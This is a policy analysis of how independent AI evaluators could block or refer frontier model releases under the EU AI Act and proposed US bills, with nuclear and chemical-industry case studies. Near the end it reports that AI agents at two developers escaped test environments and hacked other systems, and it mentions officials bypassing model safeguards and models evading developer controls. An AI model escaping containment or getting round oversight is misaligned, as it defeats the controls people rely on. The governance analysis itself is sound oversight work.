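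AI models would also need someone who can refuse them, as an importer or a port can. Frontier developers usually sell access through their own servers, large cloud companies and business customers. A law could forbid those companies to offer or buy an unapproved model, even though the model itself can cross a border in seconds and can't be physically detained. Once someone has published the weights, these checks would catch commercial use but miss much of the rest.

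The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies for only a small part of AI. Once its high-risk rules apply, they cover mainly two groups:

- biometric systems, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition, if the provider has not fully applied recognised technical standards or prefers an outside assessment (for police and immigration uses, a public authority does the work)
- AI that is a safety component of a product already subject to outside assessment, or is itself such a product, for example some medical devices and machinery.

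Providers of most other high-risk systems, including those used for hiring or credit scoring, assess their own systems. General-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models, do not need approval from a notified body or any other private body before release, although a hospital device built on one may need a private certificate. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can act against a model.

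American states haven't gone further, since even the Illinois audit does not have to end in a pass before a developer releases a model.

### Executive Order 14409 and the June shutdown

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in the first week of June 2026. It asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review as voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Yet six months later, Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

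Events after the order explain much of the difference. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, too soon after the order for a full 30-day review under it. On 12 June the government told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic complied but disputed the rationale (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). The directive came after officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and it forced a shutdown (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). The shutdown was presumably necessary because Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

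The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, as Miller reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Access began returning the next day, nearly three weeks after the directive, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

The review is legally voluntary, and a developer may release a model without permission. But in June the government showed that it can take a released model off the market and decide when it comes back. That gives developers a strong reason to get clearance first, and "approval" is a fair description of that incentive.

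The government had to use a power designed for exports to stop sales of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A licensing law would have kept the models unreleased until the regulator agreed, but they were on sale for three days. If Anthropic had published the weights, acting after three days would have been too late. The Office of Rep. Lieu, whose bill would require developers to be able to shut their models down, calls this use of export law awkward.

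An evaluator has no formal role in any of this. Its best option under the current arrangement is to persuade officials who can issue such a directive.

### Who could block a release under the American proposals

The main federal proposals differ on who tests a model and who can block its release. None clearly gives a private evaluator the final decision.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate | Who could block |
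|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Federal government, in a mandatory test, plus third-party auditors | Nobody |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026, and draft bill, October 2026 | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Government; under the draft bill, only through a federal court |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Undecided | Government, subject to challenge in court |
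| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | IVOs | Government, through a licence |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary |

OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to put their models through a federal test but give the government no power to block a model that failed. It would also set conditions on government purchasing, so a developer could lose some sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations, audits and purchasing conditions all rely on methods that do not yet exist. Without an agreed test, the purchasing conditions would be easy to challenge and weaken.

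Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse a release. The draft bill that the company later circulated in Congress narrows that power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could use it only if the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

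The word "imminent" could matter more than the numbers, because an evaluator may be able to show that a model gives substantial help with a pathogen without being able to show that anyone is about to use it. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a rival House bill, uses the same two figures in its definition of catastrophic risk but requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" rather than "imminent".

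Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that found one of the listed imminent risks would have 72 hours from finishing its assessment to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would not defer to the department or the evaluator. It would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, notes that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

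Evaluators could also certify themselves without meeting any standard, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic calls the proposals "sensible policies". After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the company would revise the part that overrides state laws and suggested later proposals would address some of the other problems.

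Anthropic has a reasonable case for involving a court. The June directive stopped its newest models within days on grounds the company considered wrong, and a judge could test those grounds. But a court that starts from scratch may take weeks to settle a technical dispute, and the draft apparently makes the evaluator's report one piece of evidence among many. The Senate negotiators' arrangement seems better suited to an urgent danger. The government would block the model first, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

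The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, comes closest to the notified-body model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. IVOs would evaluate the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had argued for truly independent monitors inside the companies.

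Under a licensing system, a release could be delayed without a court case if the developer failed to satisfy an IVO. The IVO would have a veto only if the regulator could not license a model without a favourable report from the IVO. Otherwise, it would be an influential adviser. Anyone drafting or lobbying over a licensing bill should first check whether the bill makes a favourable report a condition of the licence.

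The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released in draft on 2 December, would leave the main tests to government. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against government standards before internal or external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), this emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

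That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill this month, government evaluators might not start work until mid-2028. Private evaluators already have staff and some access, which is a practical reason to use them in the meantime.

### Whether a private body should have a veto

The case for a private veto is strongest when a release is irreversible. The evaluator has just tested the model and may be the only independent party who understands the result. If it must first persuade an agency, which must then persuade a judge, the developer may release the model before the judge rules. A veto would also make developers more likely to comply with the evaluator's milder requests.

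A private body could also be harder to misuse politically. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch, and a government that can block models on safety grounds can use that power for other reasons. An evaluator that applies published criteria has less room to block models for political reasons, though the government could still pressure it by threatening to withdraw its designation.

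Legitimacy is a serious objection to letting private evaluators stop a release. Nobody elects them, and their refusal could keep a useful technology from millions of people. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits, but wanted the government to set the binding standards. This arrangement is much easier to defend because elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable, while the private body decides whether the evidence shows that a model meets the standard.

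American constitutional law also limits the power of private bodies to make final decisions that bind others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let private coal producers and miners set binding wages and hours for others in the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it accepted a scheme in which producers proposed prices and a public commission had the final say. In 2024, a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. It held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision. A law that made an evaluator's refusal final could be challenged on the same grounds.

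Evaluators will also make mistakes, and if dangerous models are rare, most vetoes may be mistaken. Suppose 2 of every 100 models are too dangerous to release, and an evaluation catches 90% of those but wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. For every 100 models, it would block an average of 1.8 dangerous ones and 4.9 safe ones, so almost three in four vetoes would be mistaken.

That could still be worthwhile. If each veto cost society $100 million in delay, the 6.7 vetoes would cost $670 million. They would be worth it if each dangerous release they prevented would have caused more than about $370 million in harm, well below the $1 billion in Anthropic's draft. The calculation assumes that developers fix the dangerous models during the delay, and it depends heavily on the error rates, which nobody can estimate well while the methods are so new. A second evaluation within days would reduce the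 cost of false alarms.

If an evaluator could veto a release, a developer could sue it for revenue lost to a mistaken refusal, and victims could sue it over a mistaken approval. The developer's claim might be many times the evaluator's annual budget. After the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, French courts held RINA, the Italian classification society that had certified the ship, criminally liable for the pollution. If the law protected neither decision, the evaluator would fear the developer more, because the developer would normally have better lawyers. Legislators could protect evaluators from liability for refusals made honestly and on recorded evidence, while leaving them liable for reckless approvals.

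A veto also makes capture more dangerous, because a lenient evaluator can then give a developer the legal right to release. The French breast implant scandal shows that compulsory private approval can fail to protect the public. A public body could assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that developers can't shop for a lenient one. It should also exclude anyone with a stake in a rival developer, since a rival would gain from a long delay.

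A temporary hold would answer many of these objections. The evaluator's refusal would stop the release immediately for a fixed period, say 14 days, and would lapse unless a public authority confirmed it. The evaluator could act before an irreversible release, the government would keep the final decision, and the developer would have a limited wait. But the authority would need to judge the evidence within those 14 days, or developers could release dangerous models as soon as the hold expired.

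## Referring a failure to a public authority

An evaluator makes a referral when it reports a failure to a public body that has the power to act. A public authority can confirm a temporary hold on a release only if someone has sent it the evidence. The evaluator loses control over what happens next, but the authority may be able to impose sanctions that the evaluator cannot, such as daily fines or an order suspending the model.

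### Choices in designing a referral

A law or contract can permit an evaluator to refer a failure, or require it to. If referral is optional, the developer knows that the evaluator chose to report, and can hire someone else next time. A duty makes a report more likely and gives the developer less reason to resent the evaluator for it. A legal duty also helps the evaluator if the developer sues for defamation, because American law generally protects a person whom the law compels to make a statement. Someone who volunteers a statement gets weaker protection, which can be lost if they acted with malice.

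A duty to refer failures also has drawbacks. The developer's staff will be more guarded with an evaluator that has to pass on what they tell it, and an evaluator afraid of missing something may send officials every doubtful result. It seems best to require referral for a narrow class of urgent dangers and permit it for other failures.

The trigger for referral should be specific enough that an evaluator cannot easily deny it has been met. If the duty applies to "serious risk", an evaluator that wants to keep its client can call the risk moderate. It has less room to do so if the duty applies whenever testers get past a safeguard in more than 1% of attempts on a listed set of tasks. For a repairable fault, the trigger can include the developer missing the deadline to fix it. But waiting for that deadline would defeat the purpose if the developer is about to publish a dangerous model's weights.

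An authority that receives a referral needs power over the developer, staff who understand the evidence and a secure way to receive it, and few public bodies have all three. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has technical staff but no power of its own to stop a release. A state attorney general can sue but may have nobody who can interpret a biological evaluation. Sending the referral to two authorities reduces the risk of it being ignored, but gives more people access to sensitive details.

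Deadlines usually apply only to the evaluator. A good referral process would also set a date by which the authority must answer in writing, even if only to say that it will do nothing. This would stop officials from ignoring the referral, though they could still decide badly.

The evaluator also needs protection against claims that it broke a confidentiality agreement, and against losing fees or access in retaliation. After a referral, a developer could be required to pay for the rest of the contract and, if it decides to replace the evaluator within the following year, to explain why to the authority.

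### How often company auditors report illegal acts

Auditors of American public companies have had a duty of this kind since 1995, under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act must determine whether one probably happened and how it might affect the accounts. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor must also tell management and make sure that the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, knows.

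The auditor must report its conclusions to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, the managers and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects this inaction to force it to depart from its standard opinion or resign. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy in time, it must send the SEC its own report within one more business day, whether or not it resigns. Private parties cannot sue the auditor over the report's conclusions.

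Very few auditors have reported a client to the SEC under Section 10A. GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2003) counted 29 such reports up to May 2003, about four a year. In another review, GAO counted 919 announcements between January 1997 and June 2002 in which companies restated their accounts because of irregularities. Many of those cases involved no illegal act, and Section 10A requires no report to the SEC if the board deals with the problem. Some boards probably did so because they knew the auditor would otherwise have to report them. But the Enron and WorldCom frauds happened in these years, so it is hard to believe that only 29 cases required a report.

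The conditions probably explain part of the low number. An auditor that does not want to report a client can persuade itself that the managers' response was appropriate, and the duty to report then never arises. Legislators writing AI rules could copy the deadlines but leave out the condition about the managers' response. The developer would have one business day to report a serious failure, and if it did not, the evaluator would have to report it the next day.

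### Referral without a dedicated law

An AI evaluator in the United States can already refer some failures to a public authority, provided it matches the finding to one of that authority's powers.

| Finding | Where the evaluator can send it now | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer broke its published safety framework | California Attorney General | Seek a civil penalty under SB 53 |
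| The developer misled investors about safety | SEC | Investigate and sue over the statement |
| A dangerous model is on sale or about to be | Commerce Department | Persuade the developer, or stretch another power, as the government did with export controls in June |
| A dangerous model is on the European market | The European Commission's AI Office | Evaluate the model, request safeguards, restrict or recall it |

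A dangerous capability in an unreleased model is the hardest kind of failure to refer under American law, because it may not break any law. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the law defines these mostly as things that have already gone wrong, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, so a bad test result would not normally qualify.

Existing law protects reports of suspected lawbreaking better than reports of danger. The Defend Trade Secrets Act shields an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An SEC rule forbids anyone to interfere with an individual's attempt to tell the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An evaluator's employee who thinks a developer lied in a securities filing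 is therefore fairly well protected, but one who thinks an honest developer is about to release a dangerous model has much less protection. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover certain employees of the developer, not outside evaluators.

Before testing starts, the evaluator should obtain a contractual right to send listed authorities any finding above a stated level of severity, with the unredacted evidence and without the developer's consent. This right should continue after the contract ends. A developer's refusal to agree to it is useful evidence of how the developer would treat a bad result.

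The evaluator should also ask for something the recipient can do. A lawyer in an attorney general's office can start building a case from a letter that states which commitment the developer broke, on what date, and which records prove it, but may not read a forty-page report on a model's biology scores.

### Reports and deadlines in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, contains the most detailed American design for referral. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. The bill would require each "very large frontier developer" to hire an IVO licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. That class covers developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue over the previous three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The sponsors tied coverage to spending partly to spare smaller innovators,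 according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not rewrite or delay it. The IVO would also have to report within seven days of determining that new information had overturned an earlier favourable finding, that its recommended corrections were no longer adequate, or that something the developer had told the government was no longer accurate.

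| Step | After a regular report | After a report on new information |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections | Within 14 days | Within 7 days |
| IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that is adequate | Within 7 days of the answer | Within 7 days of the answer |
| Developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary | Within 30 days of the report | Within 21 days of the report |

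The developer would also have 30 days after a regular report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If an attorney general thought the developer had redacted too much, the Under Secretary would review the redactions within another 30 days.

These reports are a form of automatic referral, and they solve much of the problem seen with Section 10A. An IVO would not have to accuse its client of anything to get a bad finding to the government, because every finding would go there. The drawback is that alarming reports would arrive with the routine ones, and someone in the Under Secretary's office would have to notice them.

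The bill also provides for two kinds of referral. An IVO *may* refer a violation of the bill's section on independent verification to the federal Attorney General and to any state attorneys general who have opted in. It *must* refer a model to the Commerce Secretary if the model's risks are inadequately controlled in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must do so as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion.

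The bill does not expressly permit an IVO to refer a developer's breach of its own safety framework to an attorney general, because the duty to comply with the framework is in a different section. The IVO would still report the breach to the Under Secretary, but the developer could argue that sending the details to a state official went beyond what the law allowed. The bill lets developers impose confidentiality terms on IVOs if these are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Adding a sentence that says no such term prevents a referral would settle the argument.

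The 72-hour duty applies more widely than the word "imminent" suggests, because the bill covers any catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". The risk must exist now or soon, but the attack could be months away. An evaluator who can show that a model on sale gives real help with a weapon might meet that test without knowing of any attacker.

The measure of adequate control is much less satisfactory, because a developer passes if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore have to put a value on those benefits, which a laboratory test can't provide, and a sufficiently useful model could pass with a risk that would fail a less useful one. A developer disputing a finding would probably challenge this measure first. An IVO reluctant to report can also put off the 72-hour deadline by continuing to test, because the 72 hours begin only when it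 reaches its conclusion.

### Whether a developer must make the correction

Refusing a correction that an IVO recommends would not in itself violate the July bill. The bill sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for a developer that fails to hire an IVO, give it access, produce or publish a required report, or obtain an extra assessment that the Under Secretary has ordered. It also penalises material misrepresentations or omissions in the developer's post-assessment report. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, so a developer that said it would do nothing, and explained why, would apparently have a good defence.

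Another provision supports this reading. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO shows that it recommended adequate corrections and that the developer's failure to implement them caused the problem. The drafters evidently expected some developers to decline to make the corrections an IVO recommends.

A refusal could still become unlawful by another route:

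- If the developer's own framework already demands the correction, ignoring it breaks the separate duty to comply with the framework, which also carries up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General can ask a court to order compliance.
- The Under Secretary has to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". These might create a duty to correct, but the phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the rulemaking power as narrow. The $1 million penalty does not clearly extend to breaches of such rules either.
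- If the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order, the developer must obey it or face far larger penalties.

A developer that openly refuses may therefore face less legal risk than one that promises a correction it doesn't intend to make, because the false promise is a misrepresentation. The rule makes some sense, since honest refusals are more useful to officials than empty promises. But it leaves a wide gap when a developer rejects a recommendation and there is no emergency. A legislature could fill that gap by requiring the developer either to implement any correction the IVO calls necessary or to get the Under Secretary's written permission not to.

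The penalties that do apply would be noticeable for the smallest developers covered. Revenue of $5 billion over three years is about $4.6 million a day, so a penalty of $1 million a day would take more than a fifth of revenue. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, it would take less than 1%. In the earlier invented case, a developer gains $40 million by not spending two months on better safeguards. If it had to deny the IVO access for those 60 days to hide the problem, the maximum penalty would be $60 million. But if the developer thought it had an even chance of paying that penalty, the expected cost would be $30 million, which is still less than the $40 million gain.

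### Emergency orders

Once an IVO has referred an imminent risk, the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to act. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, and could limit the order to particular users or purposes. The order could cover a model that had not yet been released to customers.

The process would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the danger. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing within the first 10 days. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days, and has to show adequate evidence for the order.

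A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding on the current facts. No court could interfere before the order became final unless the developer had a constitutional claim. Once it was final, a court could overturn it only on limited grounds, such as arbitrariness, and suing would not automatically suspend it. Anyone who broke an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and someone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

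Like the Senate negotiators' draft and unlike Anthropic's, the bill stops the model before the order is argued over. The 45-day limit and the burden of proof on the Secretary give the developer some protection against a mistaken or politically motivated order.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, if the June directive against Anthropic's models had been based on such a risk, the government could not have used export law. It would have had to give its reasons in writing and defend its evidence within a few weeks.

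The process is weakest between the IVO's referral and the Secretary's order. The IVO has 72 hours to refer the danger "for consideration", but the bill does not set a deadline for the Secretary to consider it or require a reply. State attorneys general who have opted in can sue over missed reports or denied access, but they cannot issue an emergency order if the Secretary does nothing.

The Under Secretary may also lack the staff to advise on one. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Act creates the post in a single line of its definitions but gives it a long list of duties. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the June draft would instead have written CAISI into law, with a director and a list of technical tasks. A new office that must license evaluators, write several sets of rules and read every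 report from the largest developers could easily fall behind.

### The IVO's immunity and its licence

The bill protects an IVO from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk that materialises in a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury that the IVO caused by wilful misconduct, and the plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence.

This protects an evaluator that misses a danger, but it does much less for one that wrongly reports a danger, because the developer's lost sales would not result from a catastrophe. An IVO deciding whether to refer a doubtful case would therefore risk a claim from a rich developer if it referred the case, but face no claim from future victims if it did not. The duty to refer would give it a defence, though perhaps only after expensive litigation. Section 10A is better in this respect because it protects what the auditor reports.

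The licence, by contrast, gives an IVO a reason to act. The Under Secretary must revoke it if the IVO fails to meet its obligations, loses its independence or uses obsolete methods. The rule on inadequately protected models creates the strongest incentive, because an IVO that approved such a model can keep its licence only if it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix in a report. Each written warning therefore helps protect the IVO's business, which raises *R*, what the evaluator gains by acting. Some IVOs might respond by listing every imaginable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

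Nothing in the bill stops a developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh report, so the threat of losing its licence has to outweigh the IVO's fear of losing the client. Employees of IVOs and developers also take a risk if they report violations. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. That criticism is slightly too broad, because any member of the public could use the confidential channel for critical safety incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, more precisely notes that an employee could use that channel but would have no protection against being fired for it. The June draft had protected whistleblowers across the whole industry, with rights they could not sign away.

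The Under Secretary must review reports that developers submit through this channel, but may decline to review those from the public. A report from an unlicensed evaluator, such as a university group that finds a serious flaw in a released model, would count as a public submission and might never be reviewed.

### Trahan's revised bill

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists H.R. 9925 as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Targeted News Service reported that on 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version and promised that the full text would follow.

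The most important change is that the revised bill, as Hashim and colleagues note, does not override stronger state laws. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk, and its sponsors' summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would displace. If the revised bill passed in that form, both a state and a federal authority could receive findings from an evaluator working under the Illinois audit duty and the federal scheme, and a federal official's decision to ignore a referral would no longer be final.

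Trahan has also lost her Republican partner, Obernolte, for now. He is not formally on the new bill, but they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three main federal bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The new bill keeps the central design, in which IVOs evaluate the models and the government can block a dangerous one. Anyone planning around the July bill's deadlines or penalties should check them against the revised text.

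Neither version is likely to help an evaluator soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Under the July bill, only the emergency powers would be available from the start. The bill allows 180 days for the licensing rules, and developers need not hire an IVO until a year after the first licence. Even if the Under Secretary issued a licence on the day the rules were due, the first compulsory report could arrive about two years after the bill became law.

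### The European route

The European Commission already has the power to take a general-purpose model off the market under the EU's AI Act. It has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office. The Act has no equivalent of the IVO, so an evaluator has to get its evidence to someone the Act recognises.

The best body to refer a failure to is the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the EU's AI Office. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. An evaluator cannot issue an alert, but it can send its evidence to the panel or directly to the AI Office. A company that has built a product on the model has the right to complain that the model's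 developer broke the Act, so an evaluator's report could also reach the Commission through such a company.

An alert allows the Commission to act but does not compel it to. Under Article 92, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model if the developer's documents were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and may appoint outside experts to do the testing. A private evaluator could do this testing, but the experts must be independent of every AI provider, so an evaluator that earns most of its income from developers might not qualify.

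If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that is up to $1.5 billion, or 150 days at the FRONTIER Act's highest daily rate. The Commission can instead open a dialogue with the developer, accept its promises and make them legally binding. The July FRONTIER bill lacks that middle step.

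The main doubt is whether a referral would lead to action quickly enough. Neither the panel nor the Commission has a 72-hour deadline, and except in urgent cases, the developer normally gets at least ten working days to comment before a measure is imposed.

European law protects whistleblowers better than American law does. The Whistleblower Directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, including reports by contractors and their staff. Someone who reasonably believes they must disclose information to reveal a breach is generally not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The directive also protects organisations connected with that person through work. An evaluator's employee could rely on these protections after finding that a developer had concealed a serious risk. As in the United States, the protections apply to reports of a breach of law, so the employee should identify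 the rule the developer broke.

The Commission may soon test these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Because the investigations would have begun with the developers' own disclosures, they would not show whether an outside evaluator can start one. They may also face a legal obstacle, since some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission will be much more likely to act on an evaluator's evidence about a model on the market than on evidence about an experiment inside the company.

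### Peach Bottom

The American nuclear industry offers the best-documented case of a private evaluator working alongside a public authority that could shut a company down. Joseph Rees describes the evaluator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Electricity companies set up INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island convinced them that a disaster at any one plant could destroy the whole industry.

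INPO sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect each plant and grades the results. It keeps its reports confidential but shows the grades to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to sit among his peers. INPO's findings also matter to the industry's mutual insurer. This pressure was enough for most companies, and Rees credits INPO with a large part of the industry's improvement after 1979.

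INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but senior managers at the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran it, did little about the underlying problems. Then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room. On 31 March 1987, it ordered the plant to shut down.

The company now needed permission to restart its reactors, and it had to offer a plan. INPO thought the plan blamed the operators for a problem that began with their managers. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's chief executive an exceptionally blunt letter blaming corporate management. Within a few months, the company's president had resigned and its chief executive had retired. The NRC let the first reactor restart in April 1989, two years after the shutdown.

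INPO had made similar criticisms before the shutdown, with little effect. They carried much more weight once the company needed the regulator's consent, because the NRC would have found it hard to accept a plan that the industry's own experts had rejected. This fits the enforcement pyramid, since the severe sanction made milder ones more effective. But INPO also added a judgement that the NRC's order alone did not provide, that the company had to change its leaders as well as its operators. Rees describes a single case, and the executives might have lost their jobs because of the shutdown even without Pate's letter.

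The AI equivalent of a restart decision comes when the developer of a suspended model asks to bring it back. An independent verdict on the repaired safeguards could have mattered a great deal when the Commerce Department reviewed Anthropic's models in June. An evaluator should have such a verdict ready before officials decide.

INPO had advantages that AI evaluators lack. Every nuclear operator belonged to it, so Philadelphia Electric could not hire a more lenient inspector. The NRC licensed each plant, kept its own inspectors on site and could close a reactor overnight. The companies also believed that one operator's mistake would hurt them all. AI developers may come to believe the same after a serious accident, but at present, when one developer has to withdraw a model, its rivals can hope to win its customers.

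INPO's secrecy is harder to judge. Companies were probably more candid because their reports stayed private, but people living near Peach Bottom could not learn what INPO had been telling its managers. INPO also shared some reports with the NRC on condition that they stayed confidential. A public interest group sued to obtain them, but in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them. The court held that the government may keep commercial information confidential if a company provided it voluntarily and would not customarily release it to the public. An AI evaluator can use that precedent to reassure a developer that evidence sent to a federal agency need not become public.

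## Judging whether a threatened sanction would be carried out

By the end of 1988 anyone could see that INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom had consequences, because two senior executives had gone. AI evaluators have hardly any comparable history. A director, customer or legislator who hears that an evaluator will publish a finding or withdraw a certificate has to estimate *e*, the probability that it will act, mostly from how it earns its living and who watches it. These questions help:

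- Who pays the evaluator, and does the payment depend on the result?
- Who chooses the evaluator?
- Can the developer hire a rival after a bad result?
- Who sees the findings?
- Does anyone repeat a sample of the evaluator's work?
- Has the evaluator ever imposed the sanction, and was it on a client it could not easily afford to lose?

An evaluator can answer all of these questions from its contracts and records, so a refusal to answer is a bad sign. The hardest evidence to fake is a record of having imposed the sanction. If there is no such record, the threat may work so well that nobody tests it, but in one well-measured case from the chemical industry, the threat wasn't working.

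### A code that expelled nobody

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

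The programme's six codes list more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets. A company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress each year. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled nobody when King and Lenox examined the results about a decade later in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". INPO, by contrast, had twice given the nuclear regulator its own assessment of a plant, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown.

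King and Lenox used data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same industry, so that members would not look dirty simply because they were big.

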